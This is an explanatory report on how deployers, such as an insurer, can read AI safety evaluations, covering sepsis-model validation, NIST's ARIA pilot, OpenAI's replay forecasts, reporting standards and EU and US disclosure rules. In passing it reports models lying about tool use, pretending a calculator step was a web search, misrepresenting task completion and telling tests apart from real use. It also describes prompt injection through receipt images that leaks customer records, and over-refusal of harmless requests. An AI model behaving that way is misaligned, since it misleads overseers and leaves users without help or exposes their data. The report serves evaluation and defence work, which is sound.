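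The threshold affects the number of alerts, but it cannot explain an AUC of 0.63, which summarises performance across all thresholds. At a higher threshold, the model would also have missed at least as many of the sepsis cases. Epic's point about local tuning is stronger, because hospitals differ a lot. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a later study of the model's successor, reports that AUCs in outside tests of the original ranged from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83, which is as good as Epic's own results.

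A hospital's patients can also change after it has checked the model. Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, less than a month after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported getting too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that the new mix of patients may have made the model less accurate, but also notes that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are stretched.

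### The redesigned model

Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes two of the main changes. The new version is trained on each hospital's records, and it predicts sepsis as defined by a standard clinical definition. Epic told researchers that it had measured AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. This time the developer's figures held up fairly well. The new version also beat the old one at every site. To compare the sites, the researchers set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases they included:

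| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The thresholds show why a good average is not enough. A hospital like Michigan that used the same software with Emory's threshold of 37 would catch fewer than 60% of its cases. The researchers recommend that every hospital test the model on its own patients.

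The last row matters too, because the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour. They did this because Epic advises against relying on scores from that hour if no blood count is available. The excluded patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of the total.

When sepsis is rare, false alarms can outnumber correct ones, and the same can happen when an automated scorer looks for rare unsafe responses. MetroHealth's version wrongly flagged only 4% of patients without sepsis, but sepsis occurred in just 1.8% of the encounters tested, so four in five flagged patients did not have it. With the same error rates and Oregon's sepsis rate of 6.4%, about half of the flags would be correct.

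The results also depend on whether the calculation counts hospital visits or individual scores. The table counts each visit once. When Wong and colleagues instead checked whether each score above the threshold was followed by sepsis within four hours, the AUC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86, and staff would have had to handle 24 to 69 alerts per case. Both calculations are legitimate, but the second is more useful to a nurse deciding whether to respond to an alert.

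All four health systems had tuned the model to their own records, so the study does not show how well the model works without tuning. It also does not show whether the alerts save lives, which the researchers did not set out to measure.

### When a person uses the model

The sepsis model's score is only useful if a nurse or doctor acts on it. A chatbot depends even more on its user, who decides what to ask, which details to mention and what to believe. In a randomised study led from Oxford, Bean and colleagues found that language models did well on medical scenarios by themselves, but members of the public who used the models on such scenarios did not. A test score for the model alone therefore doesn't measure the results its users will get.

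Doctors may benefit more from the same kind of tool. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical cases both unaided and with a language model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model. Across 736 pairs of answers, changes for the better outnumbered changes for the worse by nearly five to one. That works out to physicians correcting about 110 wrong answers and giving up a little over 20 right ones.

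The two studies are compatible, since a doctor knows which symptoms to mention and can recognise a bad answer. They suggest that a deployer should ask who took part in a test. The insurer's claims staff might use an assistant somewhat as the doctors did, but its customers are members of the public. Some medical products now reach the public directly, including ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 to advise people on how urgently to seek care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* warns that the product's errors may reach patients with no clinician in between.

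### One set of applications, tested three ways

NIST has applied several kinds of test to the same products to try to find out what each kind adds. In the pilot of its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), Amironesei, Godil and colleagues tested seven applications from five organisations. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three levels of testing. Model testing uses fixed prompts to confirm that an application does what it is supposed to do. Red teamers then try to make the application break its rules. In field testing, ordinary people use it for an everyday purpose.

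The applications performed harmless tasks that stood in for riskier ones. One had to discuss television series without revealing spoilers. NIST (2025) told its red teamers that the spoilers represented private or dangerous information, so this task is the closest to the insurer's problem. The application could fail by revealing a spoiler or by withholding something it was allowed to share. Another application planned meals around dietary restrictions, and a third gave travel advice that had to be factual.

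Annotators read the conversations, and the red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires. NIST combined the answers into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. It published three examples:

| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel advice | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, television without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
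| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing one application with another, because their tasks differed. But the three scores for each application can be compared, and they differ. Of the three kinds of test, the one with fixed prompts showed the least risk for applications A and B and the most for C. Application B scored worse with ordinary users than with people trying to break it.

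The details of B's score partly explain this. Field testers gave it a middling 5 for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction, but a 0, the best possible score, for revealing spoilers. Their complaint was apparently that it told them too little. An insurer's assistant could get a similar result if it protected customers' records so strictly that it refused to discuss a caller's own claim.

The fixed prompts may explain why C's results differed between the two tests. All eight were about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, and one asked for them "the more raw, the better". Field testers chose their own meals, and presumably few wanted raw hamburgers. A deployer that saw only the model test would have thought C much riskier than its users found it. With only the field test, it might have missed how C responds to dangerous requests.

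In field testing, annotators' labels also gave higher risk scores than users' answers did. A scored 3.06 from the labels and 1.67 from the answers, and C scored 3.56 and 2.03. Users may not notice that a landmark is invented or that a recipe contains an allergen, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that an answer was safe.

The pilot was small. Model testing used only three fixed prompts for television, five for travel and eight for meals. The scores have no margins of error, and NIST lists measuring uncertainty as something it still has to develop. In 111 of 964 risk assessments, the annotator could not tell whether the application had broken a rule. The results are good evidence that the three methods can disagree, but they do not show which method is usually right.

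### Tests built from real conversations

Field tests take time and need volunteers. A developer with millions of users can instead use a new model to replay users' past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by OpenAI researchers, describes this method and compares its forecasts with what happened after release.

The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations from users who allow their data to be used for improving models, and remove identifying information. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next response. Another AI model then labels the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of responses with a given label is the forecast for that behaviour. After release, the researchers apply the same labels to real traffic and compare the rates with the forecasts.

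This avoids a weakness of ordinary safety tests, which usually use prompts chosen for their difficulty. OpenAI's system cards report results on "Challenging Prompts", real user prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe responses to 6.7% of the challenging prompts about sexual content, but only about 0.11% of its responses in ordinary use were unsafe in this way. The two figures describe different inputs and need not match, but a deployer would hope that they rise and fall together from one model to the next.

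Changes in the Challenging Prompts results often did not match changes in the rate of unsafe responses in use. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the unsafe share of responses to the test's prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in use fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 responses. On extremism, the test found no failures in any of four successive models, although the rate in use varied between 0.1 and 4.6 per 100,000. The researchers looked at 13 cases in which a rate in use had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Challenging Prompts predicted the direction of the change in seven, about as many as guessing would, and the replayed conversations predicted it in 12.

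Forecasting the size of a rate was harder. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses:

| Behaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

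The first two forecasts were excellent, but the last was 21 times too low. In "calculator hacking", the model uses its web browser as a calculator and then acts as if it had done a search. The researchers think that most of their large errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product. They estimate that if the two had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

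The researchers had preregistered the prediction that their forecasts would beat simply assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. The results did not support this prediction. The replay did better in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average. It was most useful when behaviour changed. In the 11 categories where the rate moved by a factor of at least 1.5, its forecast was closer in eight. Developers most need to know about these cases, but they cannot tell in advance which categories will change.

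OpenAI's check of its own forecasts is more credible because the researchers reported unfavourable details. They improved the replay software after GPT-5.4's release, so they made the final forecasts after the release too, though before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. They also found two mistakes in their analysis after seeing the results. Correcting these mistakes made the method look less impressive, and they no longer treat its advantage over Challenging Prompts on GPT-5.4 as confirmed.

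Replayed conversations are also much harder for a model to recognise as a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of those from each group of ordinary evaluations, but only 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones. This removes one reason to distrust the rates, though it does not show how the model would have behaved if it had believed it was being tested.

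An assistant that uses tools is harder to replay. If the new model tries to open a file, the replay must supply a plausible one, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI had another model simulate the tools' replies for about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff. At first, a model comparing real and simulated sessions picked the simulated session as the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulating model could consult the original session, the code, past tool replies and read-only network services.

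The main limitation for the insurer is that OpenAI's forecasts for ChatGPT left out traffic from the API and from business accounts, as well as conversations with attached files. The insurer's traffic would come through the API and include attached photographs and repair bills.

### A version for outsiders

Outside researchers cannot replay private conversations, but they can use public ones. Sheahan and Carroll, two of the OpenAI researchers, tried this in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026). They used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to older versions of ChatGPT in exchange for agreeing to publication. The researchers replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five newer OpenAI models and compared the results with the rates in real use.

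The forecasts were off by a factor of roughly three on average, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11. That is crude, but the rates themselves varied by a factor of ten thousand, so an outsider could at least learn which failures are common and which are rare. The errors were about 37 times larger for six categories of behaviour connected with tools and longer tasks, such as misrepresenting whether work is complete. Most WildChat conversations contain little of this kind of work and are short, with no more than two user messages in about two-thirds of the sample.

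Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four developers. Eleven of the models had also been ranked using Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings closely matched. This could mean that ordinary conversations reveal something about behaviour in extreme situations, but Sheahan and Carroll also suggest, more cautiously, that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common faults such as made-up facts. They acknowledge that the OpenAI model that judged the responses may have favoured other OpenAI models, though a second OpenAI model produced almost the same order.

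### What evidence from use leaves out

Reports of failures from the field often omit the total number of uses, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate from them. Ten published cases of an assistant revealing private data could come from ten thousand conversations or ten million. Newspapers and customer forums have only the cases that someone thought worth reporting. The Michigan researchers could calculate rates because they had the records of every hospitalisation in the study period, including those in which the model raised no alert.

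People also cannot report problems they do not notice. Customers who wrongly hear that their policy does not cover a loss may believe it. Suppose the insurer receives 12 complaints about wrong answers in a month with 40,000 conversations, a rate of 0.03%. If only one wrong answer in 20 leads to a complaint, the true rate of wrong answers is 0.6%, but the insurer cannot tell from the complaints whether the right multiplier is two or 200.

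Even complete records can miss failures. The hospitals in the 2026 sepsis study identified sepsis partly by whether a patient had received antibiotics, so a case that both the model and the doctors missed would not be counted. The alerts could also add cases to the records. If an alert prompts a doctor to order tests and antibiotics, the patient becomes more likely to meet the definition of sepsis, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new version arrived, which suggests that this effect was small.

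Logs show what users did with the software but often not what happened to them afterwards. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* draws on 116,890 encounters with Symptomate, a public website that advises people on whether to see a doctor. The sample is much larger than those in most user studies, but the logs record what people said they intended to do next, and the site is not attached to a health system whose records could show whether they did it or whether the advice was right. The sample also excludes encounters that users did not complete.

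Products change while people are measuring them. In OpenAI's data, the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of this variation. People can also apply old findings to the wrong version. The 2021 Michigan result does not apply to Epic's redesigned model, but it remains relevant to the more than 100 organisations that were still using the original as of August 2025.

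Because real conversations are private, the developer holds the best evidence about its own model and chooses which rates to publish. Users who allow their data to be studied may also differ from those who refuse, and people with sensitive problems seem especially likely to refuse.

Evidence from use also arrives late. Wong and colleagues published their first study about three years after Epic released the original model, when hundreds of hospitals had adopted it. The four-site study of the second version took more than three years to appear. Language models do not stay on the market that long. The four GPT-5 models whose traffic OpenAI analysed all entered use between August 2025 and March 2026. A developer can get some of this evidence before release by replaying old conversations, but a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a replay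 of one million. Old conversations also contain few requests for things that only the new model can do.

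## Reporting formats and legal duties to inform deployers

The insurer cannot rerun the developer's tests, and evidence from the system's use may arrive too late, so the insurer depends on what evaluators choose to write down. Several public bodies have advised evaluators on what to include. The broadest guide is *What information should AI evaluators share?* from ISED, the Canadian government department that houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

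ISED proposes that every evaluator report at least the test's purpose, the contexts of use it applies to, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest.

### The Canadian minimum

A test may represent a typical user, an expert, a criminal or a particular setting such as healthcare. It may cover a single attempt or hundreds of rewordings of one question. If the evaluator states these choices, the insurer can see whether a figure concerns people like its claimants or determined attackers.

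ISED wants the method described in enough detail for a reader to judge construct and external validity. If an AI model graded the answers, the evaluator should give that model's version and prompt, and explain how far people checked its grading. The evaluator should also describe the test questions, including their languages and when they were written. ISED gives the example of a question about who is prime minister of Canada, where the correct answer depends on the date. The correct answers to many insurance questions also vary, because the losses a policy must cover differ between countries and change with the law.

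The settings to report include the model version, the system prompt and the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. ISED's reasons for reporting them are to allow replication and to let readers work out how the test relates to their own use. Only the second reason helps a deployer who will never rerun the test. If the insurer learns that the evaluator used no system prompt, it knows that the figure describes a different product from its own.

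ISED recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. It recommends that these intervals cover other questions similar to those in the test, the wider of the two targets Keller and colleagues distinguished. It also recommends reporting when most models score near the top of a test, because small differences between their scores then mean little.

Evaluators should disclose their relationship with the developer. A reader who knows about a conflict of interest can't correct the score for it, but can look for a second test by someone without one. Anthropic goes further and says that the outside evaluators it works with should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

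The Canadian guide is voluntary and sets no minimum level of detail, so an evaluator could cover each of the five items in one vague sentence. ISED expects more evaluators to use report templates, but warns that rigid templates could encourage gaming.

### What NIST, the international network and Anthropic add

NIST's equivalent is a draft, NIST AI 800-2. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency released it in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. It was apparently still a draft in July, when the international network of government institutes published a guide that links to it. One of the draft's three main parts covers analysing and reporting results. ExecutiveGov reports that, under the draft, evaluators should quantify uncertainty with confidence intervals or standard errors.

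The two governments largely agree, and ISED describes its proposals as consistent with the American draft. NIST's draft is narrower, covering only automated benchmarks. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff, including those at deployers, but also invited comments from people who read evaluation reports, such as procurement specialists. In a separate project, NIST asked in its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) how to include descriptions of testing in a standard template for documenting models.

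*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the July guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for third-party evaluators who run existing tests. It is the most detailed of these documents on what to record. Evaluators should keep full logs of the model's answers and the AI grader's decisions, along with the exact version of the test code. They should also note whether safeguards were on and which company served the model, because the same model can perform differently at different providers.

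The network also asks for a record of how the evaluator tuned the test. It recommends splitting the questions into a handful for exploration, 70–80% for adjusting prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score, which nobody should look at during tuning. This guards against inflated rates from searching for a good scenario and then reporting its score. However, testing on fewer prompts raises the upper bound on the failure rate. If 125 of 500 prompts (25%) are kept for the final test and none produces a failure, the upper bound is 2.4%, compared with 0.6% for all 500. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that a large test can reserve less for tuning.

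But the network mostly had tests of ability in mind. It left out refusal testing, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and the interpretation of results. The insurer's 0.8% is a rate of misbehaviour that needs interpreting, so the insurer can use the guide to decide which records to ask for but not what to conclude from them.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 13, 2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. Much of the difficulty is therefore in choosing what to count. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, describes the company's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide, which would score perfectly on a test of refusals but fail people in a crisis. Anthropic wants developers to measure two opposite failures: helping with harmful requests and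 rejecting harmless ones.

For longer conversations, Anthropic fails a model if it gives an inappropriate response at any point, according to Business Standard. That rule is sensible, but it produces a failure rate per conversation rather than per response. A model that fails on 1% of its responses, independently of one another, will fail about 10% of conversations with ten responses. A deployer that compares one model's rate per conversation with another's rate per response could easily pick the worse model.

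Anthropic also asks developers to report statistical uncertainty, document their configurations and check AI graders against human experts. AI graders may miss harmful information, or give higher scores to long answers or to models from their own company. They may also pass a response because it contains a warning, even though dangerous instructions follow.

Anthropic gave more specific advice to applicants for a $5 million grant programme on users' wellbeing. *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* suggests at least 1,000 distinct items for simple single-turn tests and 100 for complex conversations. Anthropic also tells applicants to break results down by severity and to test through the same kind of access as the users they make claims about. By that standard, a test result from claude.ai is poor evidence about an assistant that an insurer builds on the API.

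Anthropic's card for Opus 5, which came out before the November recommendations, does not follow all of this advice. It gives a rate of harmless responses but not the number of prompts behind that rate.

### Two specialised formats

General guidance may not suit tests for weapons risk, because their scores mean little without a comparison. A model that correctly answers 60% of questions about laboratory problems is alarming if specialists average 30%, but much less so if they average 90%. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society.

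STREAM covers six areas. A developer explains which threat the test is relevant to, how it built and graded the test, and what it did to draw out the model's full ability. It then reports the model's performance and a baseline for comparison, usually human performance, and explains how the results affected its view of the risk. STREAM comes with a three-page template and example answers.

An insurer has little use for a biological weapons score, but any system card would be better if it stated what result would have made the developer delay the release or add a safeguard. Developers seldom include this. If a card reports only a failure rate of 0.8%, the reader can't tell whether the model passed comfortably or narrowly.

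Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) concentrated on the circumstances of a test. Anka Reuel, the Stanford researcher who told NPR about the sources of variation in AI systems, is one of them. Their *Audit Cards* record six kinds of context:

- **Auditor identity:** who ran the evaluation, with what expertise and what interests.
- **Scope:** what the evaluators examined and what they left out.
- **Methodology:** how they tested it.
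- **Resource access:** which models, information, time and computing power they had.
- **Process integrity:** whether anyone could influence the evaluation or its publication.
- **Review mechanisms:** who checked the findings, and how others can challenge them.

A table of scores would leave out much of this. SecureBio's shortened access to GPT-6 Astra belongs under resource access, and OpenAI's right to withhold information from Apollo Research belongs under process integrity. A deployer should give less weight to a finding of no problems when the evaluators had little time or information, though such limits don't show that the evaluators' conclusions are wrong.

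The formats complement each other. STREAM would show whether a biological test was rigorous, while an audit card would show whether its evaluator was free to report a bad result. Both depend on accurate entries, and a developer can fill in every field even if the test was badly designed.

### Rewriting a claim of 98%

Suppose a developer advertises that its model "refuses 98% of harmful requests". Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking what was actually measured and what claims that measurement supports, two questions scientists use in journal clubs to examine new papers.

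The advertisement doesn't state how many prompts were tested or whether the other 2% of responses were harmful. The 98% could be 49 refusals out of 50, with a 95% interval from 89% to 99.9%, or 9,800 out of 10,000, with an interval from 97.7% to 98.3%. A model can give harmless general advice without refusing, or open with a refusal and then explain how to commit the crime.

In this invented case, the developer had sent 1,000 harmful requests and received 980 refusals. Reviewers found that 12 of the 20 other responses gave harmful help. Five of the refusals did too, further down. That makes 17 harmful responses, not 20. A more useful statement would read:

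> In March 2026 we sent 1,000 harmful requests, 700 in English and 300 in Spanish, to the dated model version that customers can call. Our staff wrote the requests from our usage policy, without jailbreaks, and sent each one once, as a single message. We used the API at its default settings, with no system prompt, tools or extra filters. Two trained reviewers read every response. Seventeen responses gave help that would further the harm (1.7%, 95% interval 1.0% to 2.7%). Six of these were to English requests (0.9% of the English requests, interval 0.3% to 1.9%) and 11 were to Spanish requests (3.7% of the Spanish requests, interval 1.8% to 6.5%). The model also refused 30 of 500 harmless requests on the same topics (6%). We did not test long conversations, attached documents, repeated attempts or other languages. We trained this model and sell access to it.

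The statement is about twenty times as long as the claim, but most of the added detail helps the insurer avoid a wrong conclusion. The Spanish rate is about four times the English one. If half of the insurer's harmful requests were in Spanish, the reweighted rate would be about 2.3%. The insurer can also see that it has no evidence on long conversations or attached documents and will have to test these itself.

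The 6% refusal rate on harmless requests might matter more. Few claimants ask for help with a crime, but many might describe a burglary or a suspicious fire, and an assistant that refuses to discuss those would be little use to an insurer. The developer's 500 harmless requests covered the same topics as its harmful ones, so the insurer should measure the rate on its own claims.

The statement includes no prompts or attack techniques, so it would not help an attacker much and the developer could publish all of it. Attackers could learn from the Spanish figure which language to try first, but that risk is small here because even the Spanish requests got harmful help less than 4% of the time. Deciding how much to publish is harder when the weaknesses are more dangerous.

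### What evaluators hold back, and from whom

ISED recommends maximum transparency by default but says evaluators may need to withhold questions that contain dangerous knowledge, detailed accounts of successful jailbreaks, and questions that would cause contamination if published.

ISED's solution is tiered disclosure, with the amount of detail depending on the reader. The public gets enough to understand the results with little risk of misuse. Trusted bodies such as governments and oversight organisations may get more sensitive material under controls. Developers and "system owners" may get details of the vulnerabilities so they can fix them.

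A deployer does not fit neatly into these tiers. The insurer reads a system card as a member of the public, but it also owns the system it has built on the model. ISED mainly has in mind parties who can improve a system's safety, and the insurer could do so by changing its prompts, tools and filters. It has a good case for getting more detail than the public, though perhaps not for getting working attacks.

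Suppose an evaluator finds that instructions hidden in photographs of receipts can make a model reveal other customers' records. The evaluator could publish that attacks through images succeeded in 4% of attempts. It could tell deployers, in confidence, that receipts are a weak point and that removing the assistant's access to other customers' files stops the attack. It would give the images only to the developer and a government institute. An insurer that deploys the model could then protect its customers without having anything that would help it or a dishonest employee attack someone else.

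Developers already disclose more to some audiences than to others, but deployers seldom receive the fuller versions. Anthropic publishes a redacted version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* and gives the complete text to its full-time staff, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. It says it redacts the public version to protect intellectual property and avoid informing attackers. The outside evaluators it works with include METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

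A deployer has to take redacted documents and outside evaluators' conclusions partly on trust. It can't tell whether a missing passage would have helped an attacker or embarrassed the developer. The developer can help by marking each omission and giving the reason for it.

For hidden test sets, ISED recommends that the evaluator provide a summary of how it created and checked the questions, their general characteristics and perhaps a few synthetic examples. The insurer could learn, for instance, that the prompts are in four languages and include long conversations, without seeing any of them.

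A hidden set can also expose contamination. ISED suggests publishing part of a test, holding back the rest and comparing a model's scores on the two. If a model refuses 99% of 500 published prompts but only 93% of 500 similar hidden ones, it has probably learned to recognise the published ones, and the insurer should use the 93%. The comparison works only if both parts are equally hard. A developer can also generate new training examples from whatever the evaluator publishes, so ISED thinks evaluators must hold back a large proportion of the test to reduce the risk substantially, though how large is still under debate.

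ISED would have impartial third parties hold these tests. NIST has started a similar programme that tests models on data they have not seen. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the programme will begin with large models that process both images and text. If an independent party holds the tests, the developer cannot train on the questions, but outsiders have to trust that party's description of them.

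### What the EU's AI Act gives a deployer

None of this guidance is binding. The EU's AI Act is binding, but a company's duties depend on its role, and the Act defines roles differently from ordinary usage. A company that builds an AI system and puts it into service under its own name is the system's "provider", even if somebody else trained the underlying model. The insurer would therefore be both the provider and the deployer of its claims assistant, and a "downstream provider" in relation to the model's developer. If it bought a finished assistant from a vendor, it would normally be only a deployer.

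Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to supply instructions for use. These must include the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that a deployer can expect, along with any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change them. They must also describe foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people. A deployer of such a system is therefore legally entitled to some test results, but Article 13 does not expressly require sample sizes, confidence intervals or the test prompts.

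The insurer may not benefit, because a system that only answers questions about claims is probably not high-risk. The Act lists risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance as high-risk uses. If the assistant did that work, the insurer itself would have to meet the provider's duties, and it would need the developer's help. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply.

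Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, the kind an insurer would build on, to prepare two sets of documents. The first, set out in Annex XI, goes to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request. For the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", it must include detailed evaluation results and, where applicable, a description of adversarial testing.

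The second set, in Annex XII, goes to downstream providers. It covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, architecture, input and output formats, licence and the technical means of integrating it. Where applicable, it also covers where the training, testing and validation data came from and how the developer selected it, but not how the model performed, and no other entry in the annex lists safety test results.

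A downstream provider's one remaining argument for receiving test results is that Article 53 also requires the documents to give it "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable it to comply with the Act. It is hard to see how anyone could understand a model's limitations without some test results. However, the same article protects trade secrets and confidential business information, and a developer could reply that a general description is enough. The text does not settle which reading is correct. Developers of open-source models do not have to provide either set of documents unless the model poses systemic risk.

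The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models makes these duties more concrete. Its Model Documentation Form lists what to document and marks which items go to the AI Office, to national authorities and to downstream providers. The form has no field for safety test results, but in the accompanying text, companies that sign the code promise to answer downstream providers' requests for further information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, normally within 14 days. The insurer could use this to ask for failure rates by language and conversation length, though the developer could again cite confidentiality.

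Under the code's separate chapter on safety and security, the AI Office receives fuller reports on systemic risk, and the public may get a summary. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that an appendix to that chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The regulator is therefore entitled to much better evidence than the companies that build on the model are.

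The duties also start at different times. Article 53 has applied since August 2, 2025, although developers have until August 2, 2027, to comply for models already on the market by then. The AI Office gained the power to enforce Article 53 in August 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 13. They will apply from December 2, 2027, to uses listed in the Act, such as health insurance pricing, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

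### Two American rules

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models (those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations) to publish a transparency report when they release a new one. The report must state the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far third-party evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report.

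Anyone can read these reports without a contract or a request. But catastrophic risk in SB 53 means something like a weapon or a cyberattack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. An assistant that discloses one customer's medical history to another falls far below that threshold. The law's redaction rules are more relevant to the insurer's problem. A developer may remove material to protect trade secrets, public safety or security, but it must describe the nature of what it removed and justify the removal as far as those concerns permit.

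The American rule closest to a deployer's needs concerns hospitals. Since January 2025, a federal health department regulation known as HTI-1 has required suppliers of certified medical records software to give users access to 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supply. These include the tool's purpose, uses to avoid, the data used to build it, its measured performance, and whether anyone has validated it on data from elsewhere. A hospital considering a sepsis model could therefore check whether the model has had the kind of outside test that the Michigan researchers had to run themselves.

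The rule has a large gap because a supplier may answer that it has no information about outside validation. Even that answer is useful, because the hospital learns that the performance figures may come only from the supplier's own data. In December 2025, the department proposed removing these requirements to reduce the burden on software companies. A hospital should check whether they still apply. Either way, it can ask for the same information in its purchase contract.

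## What published reports contain and how deployers read them

Guidance and law set out what evaluators and developers should disclose, and *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examines what they disclose in practice. By June 2026 the researchers had collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, covering ability as well as safety. Their software checked each result for the details a reader would need to interpret it.

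### How Evaluation Cards work

The results come from Every Eval Ever, a public repository that stores test results in a common format. Contributors submit some results directly, and programs collect others from leaderboards and the output of popular testing software. Benchmark descriptions come from Auto-BenchmarkCards, a system in which a language model reads a benchmark's paper and web pages and fills in a structured summary. Two public catalogues add details about the AI models, such as their release dates and sizes.

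The software first splits each record into separate results. One record from Stanford University's HELM project, for example, gives six scores for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Five are for different benchmarks, and the sixth is an average, which the software marks as a summary so that it doesn't count as another test. GPT-4o's 71.3% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, then appears next to other organisations' scores on the same benchmark. The record gives the dated version of GPT-4o and the scoring rule, but lists the version of the testing software and the platform that ran the model as "unknown". A reader can conclude that this version of GPT-4o scored about 71% in HELM's test, but not that a rival model with 74% in another organisation's test is better.

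Reuel and colleagues then calculate four "signals":

- **Reproducibility:** whether the record gives the temperature and the maximum length of an answer. For agents, it must also give the plan for the run and the limits placed on it.
- **Completeness:** how many of 28 documentation fields have an entry for the benchmark, including its purpose, scoring rule and known limitations.
- **Provenance:** whether the developer or an outside party reported the result, and which risks the benchmark carries.
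- **Comparability:** whether scores for the same model and benchmark differ by more than 5% between set-ups or between organisations.

The researchers chose these signals after reviewing 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewing people who use test results. They give no grades or pass marks, partly because a developer could present thorough documentation as proof of a good test.

Readers can choose between two views. The research view lists the missing settings and the differences between set-ups. The default summary view gives the same information in plain language, for example, "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The insurer's engineers would probably want the research view, and its risk team the summary.

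### What the counts show

| Signal | Unit of the count | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric | 96.5% lacked at least one required setting |
| Completeness | 635 benchmarks | The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation |
| Provenance | 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark | 98.2% had results from one party only |
| Comparability | 181 cases where several organisations reported the same metric | 51.9% differed by more than 5% |

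Developers documented their settings even less often than outsiders did. Both groups had reported results for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. For these, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

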